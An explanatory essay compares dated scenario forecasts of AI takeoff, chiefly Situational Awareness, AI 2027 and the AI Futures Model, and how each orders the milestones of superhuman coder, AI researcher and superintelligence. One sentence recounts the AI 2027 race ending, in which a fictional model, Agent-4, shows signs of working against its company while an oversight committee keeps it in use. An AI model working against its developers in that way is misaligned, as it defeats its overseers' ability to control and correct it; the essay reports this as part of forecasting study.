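# The order of milestones in scenario forecasts of AI takeoff, 2024 to 2026

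## How AI research works and how its automation is forecast

Artificial intelligence research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. AI systems now do part of this work. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a disagreement about where this leads. Some expect AI research to become fully automatic and AI capabilities to climb very fast as a result. Others see the use of AI in research as one more step in the long history of software tools.

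Since 2024, several forecasters have written dated scenarios of how full automation might come about. These run from AI that writes code, through AI that does research, to AI that outperforms people at every kind of thinking. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, argued in his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*, released on 4 June 2024, that AI able to do an AI researcher's job was plausible by 2027, with vastly superhuman AI perhaps a year behind it. Two months later, Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the argument rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

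In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation, published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025). It tells the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, that reaches superintelligence at the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues aimed for predictive accuracy, and they made the story concrete so that people could check years later who had been right.

### The research loop

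In the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner describes an AI researcher's job as a short cycle of reading the literature and coming up with ideas, implementing experiments to test them, and interpreting the results.

A researcher might suspect that a language model would learn more from the same text if training began with easy passages and moved on to hard ones. She first has to design a test, such as training two small models that differ only in the order of their text, and choose a score for comparing them. She writes the code that sorts the text, tries it on a tiny model to catch bugs, and waits her turn for the chips. The run takes two days, and the model trained on sorted text scores slightly higher. She then has to decide whether the difference is real or noise, whether it would hold in a model a thousand times larger, and whether to use her next turn on the chips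 for a bigger version of the test, a variant, or another idea.

Small experiments cannot always replace large ones. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, which draws on interviews with AI researchers, reports that some new algorithms work at large scale but not at small scale. Interviewees named chips for large experiments, and the time those experiments take, among the likely bottlenecks.

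Inside a large company, many such loops run side by side. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a technical supplement to the scenario, sketches a typical month. One big training run takes most of the computing power. The research teams share the rest, and each does about one small run a week, with miniature runs in between for debugging. Ideas that work at one size move up to the next, and the best go into the big run. While one team writes code, the chips run another team's experiment.

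If a company's chips are already busy, programmers who worked ten times faster would not produce ten times as many results, because the extra experiments would have to wait for chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland still expect a sizeable gain from faster coding, because programmers with time to spare can catch bugs before a run starts, design smaller experiments, and stop a failing run early.

### Choosing experiments and carrying them out

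Kokotajlo and Lifland divide the loop into two kinds of activity. *Experiment selection* covers having ideas, ranking them, and working out what a result implies. *Experiment implementation* covers writing the code, running it, and monitoring the run. In the example, selection includes the hunch about easy passages, the verdict on the slight lead, and the choice of what to try next. Implementation includes the sorting code, the debugging, and the two days of monitoring.

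The boundary between engineering and research taste is a little blurry. The story in *AI 2027* counts designing an experiment as engineering, along with implementing it, and uses "research taste" for deciding what to study and which experiments to run. Most of the argument over the order of milestones still depends on this division. If AI masters implementation first, human scientists will for a time choose the questions and direct large teams of AI agents that do everything else. That period will hardly exist if AI learns to choose well at about the same time as it learns to code well.

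The time a research task takes is a poor guide to its importance. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed researchers about how they spend their time. According to Epoch AI's summary of the interviews, they described forming hypotheses and planning research as vital but relatively small parts of the time spent on a project. An AI system could therefore take over most of the hours in a research job while people still chose the hypotheses and plans that determine whether the rest of the work is worthwhile.

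Aschenbrenner makes a related point, taken from economics, that when 70% of a process is automated, the remaining 30% soon becomes the bottleneck. Suppose the steps of the loop have to follow one another and AI did 70% of them instantly. The other 30% would take as long as before, so the whole loop could run at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times faster.

### Compute, software and effective compute

AI systems improve for two broad reasons. Developers can use more *compute*, or computing resources, which in practice means more chips, better chips or longer training runs. They can also improve the *software*, meaning the algorithms and data that turn compute into capability. A company that trains its next model on ten times as many chips has made progress through compute. If sorting the training text lets a model reach the same score after half the training, that is progress through software.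 In April 2025, *AI 2027* attributed about half of AI progress at the time to better algorithms.

*Effective compute* combines the two in a single number. Aschenbrenner's example is an algorithm that matches the old performance with a tenth of the training compute: it counts as a tenfold increase in effective compute, just as ten times the chips would. In symbols,

$$E = C \times A$$

where $C$ is the compute that goes into training and $A$ is the efficiency of the algorithms relative to some starting year. Ten times the compute and ten times the efficiency make a hundred times the effective compute. Since the factors multiply, it is convenient to count in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), which add:

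$$\log_{10} E = \log_{10} C + \log_{10} A$$

Aschenbrenner estimated that compute and algorithmic efficiency had each been growing by roughly half an order of magnitude a year, so effective compute grew about tenfold annually. For compute, he relied on public estimates by the research group Epoch AI that OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) took 3,000 to 10,000 times as much raw compute to train as its GPT-2 (2019). The evidence on algorithms was weaker. Researchers had good data for image recognition, where the compute needed for a given performance fell by about half an order of magnitude a year between 2012 and 2021, but the leading companies had stopped publishing their efficiency gains for language models. From public information, he inferred that better algorithms added a further factor of 10 to 100 in effective compute between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

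He excluded "unhobbling" from this sum. He uses the word for changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as letting it reason step by step or giving it tools. *AI 2027* defines algorithmic progress differently and includes even a change of paradigm, such as the move from game-playing systems to language models. Similar rates of algorithmic progress in two forecasts can therefore refer to different things.

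In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland gave a reason for plotting capability against this abstract quantity instead of the calendar. Spending on chips and researchers cannot keep growing at its recent pace for long without large returns from automation, so progress could slow, while AI help could speed it up. Because either change would bend a trend plotted against dates, a trend plotted against the inputs to AI development is more likely to hold.

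The AI Futures Project acknowledged a weakness in this measure in its forecast update of the same month. Calling an algorithm twice as efficient requires a test on which the old and new models count as equally capable, and the estimate depends on which test is used. The group added that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability is "increasingly fraught". Its website now shows an index of benchmark performance by default, although the model still uses effective compute.

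### An intelligence explosion from software alone

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, whom Aschenbrenner quotes. Good reasoned in 1965 that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design better machines, which could design better ones still.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* defines a software intelligence explosion as AI becoming dramatically more capable through software improvements on existing hardware. AI systems find better algorithms, and these produce more capable AI systems that search for the next improvement. Kokotajlo and Lifland concentrate on this loop because it is fast. A company can use a better algorithm almost immediately, but it has to wait for a factory to make chips from a better design.

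Whether the loop speeds up or peters out depends on how fast new ideas get harder to find. A simplified model that Kokotajlo and Lifland use for part of their forecast helps here. Suppose that each doubling of all the research effort spent so far, $R$, produces $r$ doublings in the value of the AI systems' research labour. That value is then proportional to $R^r$. If AI does all the research, its labour is also what adds to $R$, so

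$$\frac{dR}{dt} \propto R^{r}$$

If $r$ is above 1, each doubling of $R$ takes less time than the one before, and progress accelerates. If $r$ is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. If $r$ is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and growth slows even though AI is doing all the work. The equation leaves out the chips needed for experiments, whose supply is assumed not to grow along with the number of researchers. Aschenbrenner considers the limited supply of chips the most important bottleneck, but he doubts it would stop automated researchers from speeding up progress tenfold.

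Software can also improve only so far on given hardware, and faster research reaches that limit sooner without raising it. *AI 2027* illustrates this with its "AI R&D progress multiplier", or research speed-up, which is how many times faster software improves with AI help than with human labour alone. With a speed-up of 1.5, one week with AI brings as much progress as a week and a half without it. Suppose the cost of training a model of some fixed ability has been halving every year, and the speed-up jumps to 100. The cost would then halve every 3.65 days. If human researchers would have reached the limit after five to ten more halvings, AI researchers would reach it after 18 to 37 days.

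### Scenarios, modes and medians

Forecasters mostly date the automation of AI research by extrapolating a trend. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) compares these extrapolations. Aschenbrenner extrapolated effective compute to a level at which he judged a model could replace an AI researcher. The *AI 2027* team extrapolated the time horizon, a measure from the testing organisation METR of the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. The Epoch paper objects that both trends follow what is easy to measure, and that fine-tuning a small model is very different from coordinating five projects at once with no clear criterion of success. It proposes tracking the job itself, which it breaks into more than sixty tasks, but concedes that future AI might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research.

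There is no trend to extrapolate for the steps after automated coding, so Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the human-only time for each one, which is how long people would need without AI help and on fixed hardware. They then shorten that time by the research speed-up they expect. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

A scenario forecast turns estimates like these into one dated story, while a probability distribution assigns probabilities to all the dates at which something might happen. The two can look very different even when the same people produce them. In the *AI 2027* story, AI outdoes the best human coders in March 2027 and superintelligence arrives in December 2027. Starting from the same March milestone, the supplement gives a median of April 2028 for superintelligence, with an 80% range from June 2027 to after 2100.

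The year in the title also needs careful interpretation. The *mode* of a distribution is its most likely value, while the *median* is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. In an invented example, a forecaster gives an event a 5% chance of happening before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, with the rest trailing off over the following decades. The mode is 2027, though the event has only a 20% chance of happening that year, and the median is near the end of 2029.

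According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median forecast in April 2025 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. The *AI 2027* story had been based on Kokotajlo's earlier median of 2027. When he moved his median later, the team kept the year because it was still his mode, or single most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying, as co-author Scott Alexander admitted in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Several newspapers later compared the old mode with newer median-based forecasts and so overstated the delay. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035.

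Each specific event added to a scenario makes it less likely to come true as written. But Lifland points out that a scenario made only of the most likely event at each moment would also be wrong, because it would be too calm. If an upheaval has a 3% chance of happening each month, most likely none will happen in any given month, but the chance of at least one over two years is about 52%.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend treating AI forecasts as defence planners treat contingencies, as situations to prepare for rather than point estimates to optimise around. That seems right for the dates, but the order of events is somewhat different, because events can happen years later than forecast and still occur in the predicted order. Lifland recalls that by the time the numerical work for *AI 2027* was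 ready, changing the story's dates would have taken too much rewriting, but that the takeoff forecast did inform where the milestones were placed relative to one another.

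## The order of milestones in Situational Awareness, AI 2027 and later forecasts

The forecasts differ most over what comes just before automated AI research. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) expected a general-purpose AI worker that could do almost any remote job, including AI research. *AI 2027* puts a superhuman coder (SC) first, then an AI that can do the rest of the research job, and finally an AI better than humans at every other kind of thinking.

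### From chatbot to automated researcher

Aschenbrenner started from GPT-4, which he compared to a smart high-school student. He expected models to overtake college graduates in 2025 or 2026, and probably to outperform people with doctorates and the best experts in a field by the end of 2027. Much of the added intelligence would come from growth in effective compute. Unhobbling would turn the chatbot into an agent that works through a task by itself instead of answering one message at a time.

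He says this would take three changes. The model would have to absorb a company's documents, code and conversations, as a new employee does in the first month. It would have to use a computer as a person does, including for email and video calls. It would also have to think for much longer. He estimates that a model in 2024 could reason coherently for a few hundred tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), equivalent to a few minutes of human thought. Millions of tokens would correspond to months of work on a single project.

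In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner describes a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that joins a company, messages its colleagues, and works independently for weeks to finish a large project. Companies have to change their routines to use less capable AI, but they could take on a drop-in worker much as they take on a person. He therefore thought that AI's economic value might jump when the worker arrived, because firms would not yet have made full use of the earlier, weaker models.

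Aschenbrenner uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, and he expected the same systems to be able to do nearly every remote job. The remote worker and the automated researcher are therefore better read as two descriptions of the AI he thought plausible for 2027 than as separate milestones.

His argument for superintelligence requires automating only the work of AI researchers. Sceptics had pointed out that robots lag far behind language models, and that biology depends on laboratory work and experiments on people. He answers that AI researchers at the leading companies do their whole job on a computer. Those companies also know this job unusually well and have a strong incentive to automate it. And some of the biggest advances of the previous decade were simple, such as adding a normalisation step, adding a layer's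 input to its output, or fixing a bug in work on how to scale models up. Their simplicity is good evidence that an AI could implement them, but weaker evidence that it could have found them, since a one-line change can be hard to pick out from thousands that do nothing.

*Situational Awareness* places robotics and most other sciences after superintelligence. It adds that if AI research is easier to automate than biology, an intelligence explosion might come before AI enables extreme biological attacks, and the world would miss the warning that a smaller biological disaster could have given. In *AI 2027*, a warning comes just before AI has fully taken over research. In July 2027, outside testers retrain a cheap public model on biological-weapons data and find it frighteningly good at guiding amateurs.

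Once a company has one automated researcher, it can run many copies. To estimate how many, Aschenbrenner starts from the price of GPT-4 Turbo, about three cents per thousand tokens, which comes to 33,000 tokens for a dollar. He supposes that the leading companies' chips in 2027 will equal tens of millions of Nvidia A100s, each costing about a dollar an hour. At that price the chips would produce roughly a trillion tokens an hour. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, the number of human equivalents is

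$$\frac{10^{12}}{6{,}000} \approx 170 \text{ million}$$

He rounds this to 200 million and sets aside half the chips for experiments, which leaves 100 million researchers working day and night. A company could also run fewer, faster copies, perhaps a million at 100 times human speed.

The estimate assumes that the price of a token stays about the same while models improve. It also counts tokens, not results, so it describes 100 million researchers only if 6,000 tokens are worth an hour of a researcher's time. The numbers in *AI 2027* are much smaller. OpenBrain's AI coding workforce in March 2027 matches 50,000 of the best human coders at 30 times normal speed, or 1.5 million at normal speed. The total is smaller partly because the company spends only about 6% of its computing power on running its AI coders.

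The step from researcher to superintelligence depends on Aschenbrenner's claim that these copies would make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year. At his estimated rate of half an order of magnitude a year, a decade of progress is five orders of magnitude, similar to the increase in effective compute between GPT-2 and GPT-4. He considers the claim conservative because it assumes only a tenfold acceleration from about a million times as much research effort.

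Aschenbrenner said the best counterargument he had heard came from a friend, James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics already study machine learning, yet perhaps a thousand people inside the leading companies do most of the work that advances the frontier. Bradbury attributed this to the academics' lack of chips. If he is right, a hundred million extra researchers with no extra chips would face the same constraint. Aschenbrenner replied that few academics had been working on language models, and that those who did lacked the companies' accumulated know-how. He added that Google DeepMind was rumoured to have far more chips for experiments than OpenAI, yet did not seem to be far ahead in algorithms. The rumour is thin evidence, and Bradbury's point remains a serious objection about the speed of progress. It does not change the order of milestones, because later advances would still follow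 automated research even if they came slowly.

This main account has no separate stage for coding, although Aschenbrenner did expect AI resembling junior software engineers within a couple of years. An optional passage on why takeoff might be slower includes a coding stage. He writes there that AI ability is uneven, and that a system might code better than the best engineers while still having blind spots in other parts of the job. He sketches a "proto-automated-engineer" in 2026 or 2027, systems that automate more than 90% of research in 2027 or 2028, and superintelligence in 2028 or 2029. This order is close to the one *AI 2027* adopted ten months later.

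### From Agent-1 to Agent-5

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain focuses on AI that speeds up AI research, to stay ahead of its American and Chinese rivals. Agent-1, which it finishes training in late 2025, is good at many things but best at speeding up this research. It solves well-specified coding problems very quickly but fails at simple long tasks, such as beating a video game it has never played. Agent-2 follows in January 2027. It designs and carries out experiments almost as well as the top human experts, but its research taste only matches that of an OpenBrain scientist at the 25th percentile.

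Agent-3 reaches the superhuman coder milestone in March 2027. OpenBrain keeps its human engineers to manage the copies, since they still have better research taste. This has proved hard to train because feedback is slower and there is less data. The company then has Agent-3 copies write exercises to train it, in which a thousand copies share a few hundred chips and a research problem, and score higher for more impressive results. By June, only OpenBrain's best researchers still contribute, through their taste and planning.

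Agent-4 makes even these people unnecessary, since a single copy does better AI research than any human. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which arrives in November. In AI research, Agent-5 is twice as far above the best human as the best human is above a typical OpenBrain scientist. It has had no special training in other fields but can quickly teach itself to surpass the experts in them. By December it is better than the best human employee at any task. AI takes over ordinary jobs more slowly than AI research, which it has already taken over by October 2027, when it does a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024.

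In the scenario, each milestone helps bring about the next. AI coders build the training exercises that produce AI researchers, and those researchers design the AI that surpasses everyone at everything. A delay in reaching one milestone would delay the milestones that depend on it.

The table below compares the story's dates with the estimates in the supplement by Kokotajlo and Lifland, who assumed that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and that training compute does not grow afterwards. SAR stands for superhuman AI researcher, SIAR for superintelligent AI researcher, and ASI for artificial superintelligence.

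| Milestone | Fictional model | Date in the story | Gap since the previous milestone | Supplement's median | Supplement's 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC | Agent-3 | March 2027 | – | March 2027 (assumed) | – |
| SAR | Agent-4 | August 2027 | 5 months | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 |
| SIAR | Agent-5 | November 2027 | 3 months | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 |
| ASI | Agent-5 | December 2027 | 1 month | April 2028 | June 2027 to after 2100 |

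The August date for the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) comes from an appendix to *AI 2027*, while the narrative introduces Agent-4 in its September chapter. The last two dates from the story belong to the "race" ending, in which an oversight committee votes 6 to 4 in October to keep using Agent-4 despite signs that it is working against the company. The superhuman coder and the SAR both arrive before that vote.

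The ranges in the table overlap heavily, but the simulation behind it fixes the order of the milestones. Each simulated history adds a length of time for each gap between milestones, and that time can be zero or close to it but never negative, so no history could put the researcher before the coder.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch about two of the gaps. Four of them estimated a little over half a year between SC and SAR, and three estimated a year between SAR and SIAR. The supplement has about 0.3 years for each. The forecasters' answers are evidence that the gaps may be longer than in the story, but they are not evidence about the order of the milestones, because the questions assumed it.

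### Later versions of the sequence

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) keeps the basic order and divides it into three stages. The first ends with the automated coder (AC), which could replace a company's entire coding staff. The second ends with SAR, whose research taste matches the best human researcher's. In the third, AI improves itself without human help, reaching SIAR, then top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), then ASI.

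The same formulas apply in all three stages, but different things limit progress in each. After AC, further improvements in coding matter less and less, because the company is waiting for its experiments to finish. How long the second stage lasts depends partly on how much research taste AI already has when coding is automated. If coding and taste have improved together, the stage is short.

TED-AI is new to the list, and its position is the least certain. The model mainly tracks how well AI does AI research. Its milestones for general ability are estimated from research skill, using a conversion that the AI Futures Project calls "very rough".

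With Kokotajlo's settings, the model reached AC in about 2029, while Lifland's own median was mid-2032. Lifland gave superintelligence a 30% chance of arriving within one year of AC and a 60% chance within three. Kokotajlo intuitively expected "basically the same sequence of events described in AI 2027", perhaps a year or two slower and with no company as far ahead as OpenBrain.

*AI 2040*, the group's next big scenario, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is a recommendation, unlike the earlier one. In it, the governments of the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence until 2040. Because 2040 is a target, the date to compare with December 2027 in the earlier scenario is 2030, when superintelligence would have arrived without their intervention. In both scenarios, the date of the final milestone depends on a political decision, which estimates of technical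 difficulty cannot predict.

### Forecasts without a coder stage

Some forecasts predict broadly capable AI without describing an earlier period in which AI has mastered only coding. One is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It describes "powerful AI" that is expert in most fields at once as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase *AI 2027* applies to OpenBrain in June 2027. The AI Futures Project counted Anthropic and OpenAI among the most optimistic forecasters, with dates around 2027 and 2028. A prediction of broadly capable AI can come true whether or not AI masters coding first, so it cannot be used to test the order of the milestones.

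Tom Davidson's 2023 model of takeoff, which the AI Futures Project partly built on, measures progress by the share of tasks that AI can do. It splits AI research into many tasks and estimates how much additional effective compute it takes to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. This allows for a long period of partial automation without specifying what work people would still do, such as choosing experiments or checking code.

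Erdil and Barnett come closest to reversing the order. They argue, in a position Kokotajlo and Lifland discuss in their supplement, that AI research requires such a broad set of abilities that AI might automate general labour first. In that case the economy would change before research did, and there would be no secretive period in which one company's AI advanced rapidly while most people went on working as before.

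Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that AI research takes broad abilities, but they still expect it to be automated early because companies want to automate it first, have plenty of data on it, and can do it without physical work. They also point out that coding has been one of the occupations most exposed to automation so far. This supports placing the automation of coders early in the order, but it is weaker evidence for placing researchers there, since the dispute is about the parts of their job other than coding.

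The next table compares the forecasts that give dates.

| Forecast | Order of milestones | Dates | Time from first date to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, main account | Remote worker and automated researcher together, then superintelligence | 2027, then about 2028 | About 1 year |
| Aschenbrenner, slower variant | Near-complete engineer, near-complete researcher, superintelligence | 2026–27, 2027–28, 2028–29 | About 2 years |
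| *AI 2027*, race ending | SC, SAR, SIAR, ASI | March, August, November and December 2027 | 9 months |
| AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo | AC, SAR, SIAR, TED-AI, ASI | AC about 2029, TED-AI end of 2030 | 1 to 2 years |
| AI Futures Project, Lifland | AC, SAR, SIAR, TED-AI, ASI | AC mid-2032, TED-AI start of 2035 | About 2.5 years |
| AI Futures Project, without government action | ASI only | 2030 | – |

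The TED-AI dates are Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians as of January 2026. The difference between two medians is only a rough guide to the gap a forecaster expects between the milestones.

### Order by definition and order by evidence

Part of the order follows from the definitions of the milestones. Coding is one part of AI research, so an AI that does the whole research job better than the best human must also be able to do the coding. Kokotajlo and Lifland state explicitly that the superhuman coder (SC) therefore cannot come after the superhuman AI researcher (SAR).

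The point is easier to see with a little notation. Let $t_i$ be the date at which AI masters skill $i$. AI has mastered a whole set of skills only once it has mastered the last of them, so the date for the set is the latest $t_i$ in it. Coding skills are a subset of research skills, which are a subset of all cognitive skills, and a larger set cannot be complete before a smaller one inside it:

$$\max_{\text{coding}} t_i \;\le\; \max_{\text{research}} t_i \;\le\; \max_{\text{all}} t_i$$

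The signs are "less than or equal to", so milestones can share a date. The first two coincide if the last research skill that AI masters is a coding skill. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, or very nearly one. They note that people have a poor record of guessing which skills will be hard to automate. It may also be that great engineers and great scientists plan and notice when they are stuck in much the same way, and differ mainly in what they know.

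The last two milestones, the superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence, would arrive together if AI research is among the hardest things people do. AI would then overtake lawyers, economists and biologists while human scientists were still running the AI companies. By the time it could do those scientists' job too, it would have little left to master. Superintelligence still could not come before the other milestones, because its definition covers virtually every cognitive task.

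*AI 2027* therefore predicts that some part of research will take noticeably longer to automate than coding, and that some work outside AI research will take longer to automate than AI research itself. Evidence could count against either prediction, and if one is wrong, the scenario loses a stage without violating any definition.

Some milestones come in a fixed order because the later one requires more of the same ability. SIAR follows SAR for this reason, and ASI follows TED-AI. SIAR and TED-AI have no such fixed order, since SIAR requires being far better than the best human in one field, while TED-AI requires matching the best humans in virtually every field. An AI could reach either without the other, so the AI Futures Project is making a forecast when it lists SIAR first.

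Even SAR and TED-AI could in principle arrive in the reverse order. The 2025 supplement requires SAR to be fast and cheap enough to run in large numbers, whereas the short definition of TED-AI covers only quality. An AI that matched every human expert but was too expensive to run in large numbers might count as TED-AI but not yet as SAR.

### The chance of a whole chain

The essay *AGI: Probably Not 2027* raises a common objection to these scenarios, that uncertainty compounds over a chain of uncertain steps. If a scenario needs four independent events to happen on schedule and each has a 70% chance, the chance of all four is $0.7^4$, or about 24%. A reader who finds each step believable can easily overestimate the chance of the whole scenario.

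In the supplement, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate median gaps of 0.3 years from SC to SAR, 0.3 from SAR to SIAR and 0.16 from SIAR to ASI. These add up to about nine months, which would put superintelligence in December 2027, as in the story, if superhuman coders arrived in March. But their median for the whole period from SC to ASI is thirteen months. It is longer than the sum of the separate medians because the distributions are skewed. No gap can be shorter than zero, but either of the last two could last for decades, and one long gap is enough to delay superintelligence. On their figures, if superhuman coders arrived in March 2027 but training compute stopped growing, there would be at least a 10% chance that superintelligence still did not exist in 2100.

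But the 24% in the example assumes the four steps are independent. If the same facts about the world made all four easy or all four hard, they would tend to succeed or fail together, and with perfect correlation the chance of all four succeeding would be 70%. The AI Futures Project built some of this correlation into its model by linking how quickly AI improves at coding to how quickly it improves at research taste. In 17% of all its simulations, and in 35% of those where the superhuman coder arrives in 2027, better taste alone drives a feedback loop at least as strong as the one in the 2025 forecast.

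The link is plausible because both skills depend on the same models and training methods, but it is partly an assumption that the modellers chose. Kokotajlo doubts one of its consequences, that takeoff tends to be faster if coding is fully automated early. If that automation comes late, companies will have far more chips by then, and the later steps could go extremely quickly. The correlation therefore weakens the objection, but nobody has measured by how much.

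The *AI 2027* team also replies that the story is only one path. They started over many times and explored many other branches while writing it. They say they are "not particularly attached" to this version, and they invite critics to write their own branch from the point where they think the story first goes wrong. This is a fair answer to the charge of false confidence, but it means that the story cannot serve as evidence that the milestones will arrive in the order it gives. To judge that order, a reader would want to know how many of the discarded branches shared it, and *AI 2027* gives no count.

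Forecasting only the order of the milestones means multiplying fewer probabilities, because the order doesn't depend on whether superhuman coders arrive in 2027 or 2040, or on how long the gaps are. The forecast can still fail if two milestones arrive together, leaving no distinct stage between them. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate about an 85% chance of a distinct period in which AI has mastered coding but not the rest of research. Their model rules out a tie between the superintelligent researcher and superintelligence, because the gap can approach zero but never reach it. Someone who agreed with Erdil and Barnett about how broad a job AI research is would think it much more likely that these two arrive almost together.

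## What counts as a superhuman coder, and when one is expected

Whether AI masters coding before the rest of research depends partly on how mastery is defined. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), another supplement to *AI 2027*, defines the superhuman coder (SC) very strictly. The AI must be able to do any coding task in AI research that the AI company's best engineer can do, in any researcher's specialty, and finish it on average in a thirtieth of the time. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies of the AI as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing power.

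At a company with 500 research engineers, 15,000 copies would work at once, and each would finish in a day what takes the best engineer 30 days. Speed is measured by finished tasks, so an AI that wrote code only ten times faster than a person could still meet the requirement by making far fewer false starts. Coding includes implementing experiments but not choosing them. Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that the first SC would have at least the research taste of a median researcher at a leading company, but left this out of the definition.

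In December 2025 the AI Futures Project changed its headline milestone to a weaker one, the automated coder (AC). An AI qualifies if, with 5% of the compute of a leading company today, it could do all the company's coding without human coders as fast as the human coders could without AI. Informally, the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

Both definitions allow the AI 5% of compute. An AC only has to match the coding staff the company actually has. An SC has to provide 30 times as many workers, each 30 times as fast as the company's best coder, so it does 900 times the work of a staff of the same size made up entirely of the company's best coders.

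An AI can pass the AC test while human coders are still very useful. Suppose a coding project takes a human team 20 days, 19 of them on routine work and one on a difficult part. The AI does the routine work in minutes but needs 20 days for the difficult part. Working alone, the AI takes as long as the team, so it counts as an AC. If people do the difficult part and the AI does the rest, the project takes one day.

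### Two borderline cases

An AI might write nearly all of a company's code while people tell it what to write, but neither definition depends on who types the code. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog distinguished two arrangements. In the first, a programmer plans a component and gives the AI a prepared code repository to build it in. In the second, a manager describes what the system should do, and the AI plans the component and sets up the repository itself. The first arrangement fails the AC test if the work would stall once the programmers left.

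A large increase in code can also bring a much smaller increase in research. METR (2026) used a standard economic formula, the Cobb–Douglas function, to estimate the difference. If researchers spend a share $\beta$ of their time on coding, and AI multiplies their output of code by $M$ without helping with anything else, their research output rises by a factor of

$$U = M^{\beta}$$

If coding takes half of researchers' time and code output rises eightfold, while researchers still do the other half of the work themselves, $U = \sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8. The formula assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. If it could not, the gain would come only from the coding time saved and would be $1/(0.5 + 0.5/8)$, or about 1.8.

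The other awkward case is an AI that excels at clean tasks and fails at messy ones. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, AI can complete software tasks half the time that are about 20 times as long as those it manages on METR's tests, if the results are easy and cheap to check. The author had expected about four times. On a random selection of tasks inside AI companies, AI manages tasks only a third to a half as long as on METR's tests. An AI that managed 10-hour tasks on METR's tests might therefore manage 200-hour tasks that are easy and cheap to check, but only three- to five-hour tasks from a company's everyday work.

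Such an AI is not an SC, because the best engineer can do the messy tasks too. It could be an AC if it were only slow at them, like the AI that takes 20 days over the difficult part of the project. If it cannot do them at all, it is not an AC either, because a company that fired its coders would soon be stuck, however quickly the AI did everything else.

### How the 2025 forecast dated the superhuman coder

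Lifland and Jurkovic used two methods. The simpler one, *time-horizon extension*, projects METR's time horizon forward until it is long enough for a superhuman coder. In the latest data they had, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person about 15 minutes. They estimated that this horizon was doubling every 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's figures of about 7 months since 2019 and 3.5 months since 2024.

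The forecasters disagreed widely about how long a time horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's median was a month and a half of work, and Lifland's was ten years. Lifland's figure allows for the difference between METR's tests and real work. By the supplement's estimate, a horizon of six months on real tasks corresponds to about ten years on an extended version of the tests.

At 2,000 working hours a year, Jurkovic's threshold of a month and a half is 250 hours, a thousand times as long as 15 minutes. Reaching it takes about 10 doublings, or 45 months if each takes 4.5 months. Lifland's threshold of ten years takes about 16 doublings, or 73 months. But Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that growth would be *superexponential*, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. Jurkovic's threshold would then be 29 months away and Lifland's 37, narrowing the gap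 between them from more than two years to about eight months.

The method adds about four months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies have better models than the ones they have released. It then shortens the total to allow for AI speeding up its own development. Both forecasters' medians were 2027.

Their preferred method, *benchmarks and gaps*, starts from RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of research engineering tasks with numerical scores. The best AI score was about 0.6, and they put the best human's at about 1.5. They estimated when AI would reach 1.5, then listed the gaps that would remain. The next table gives their median estimates for each gap, in months of progress at the 2024 pace. The last column combines the estimates of two forecasters from FutureSearch, the company that also supplied estimates for the takeoff supplement.

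| What the AI must learn to handle | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long projects with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Projects with no tests and only a vague description | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that depend on one another | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The exact projects of a leading AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
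| The speed and number of copies an SC needs | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything they had overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

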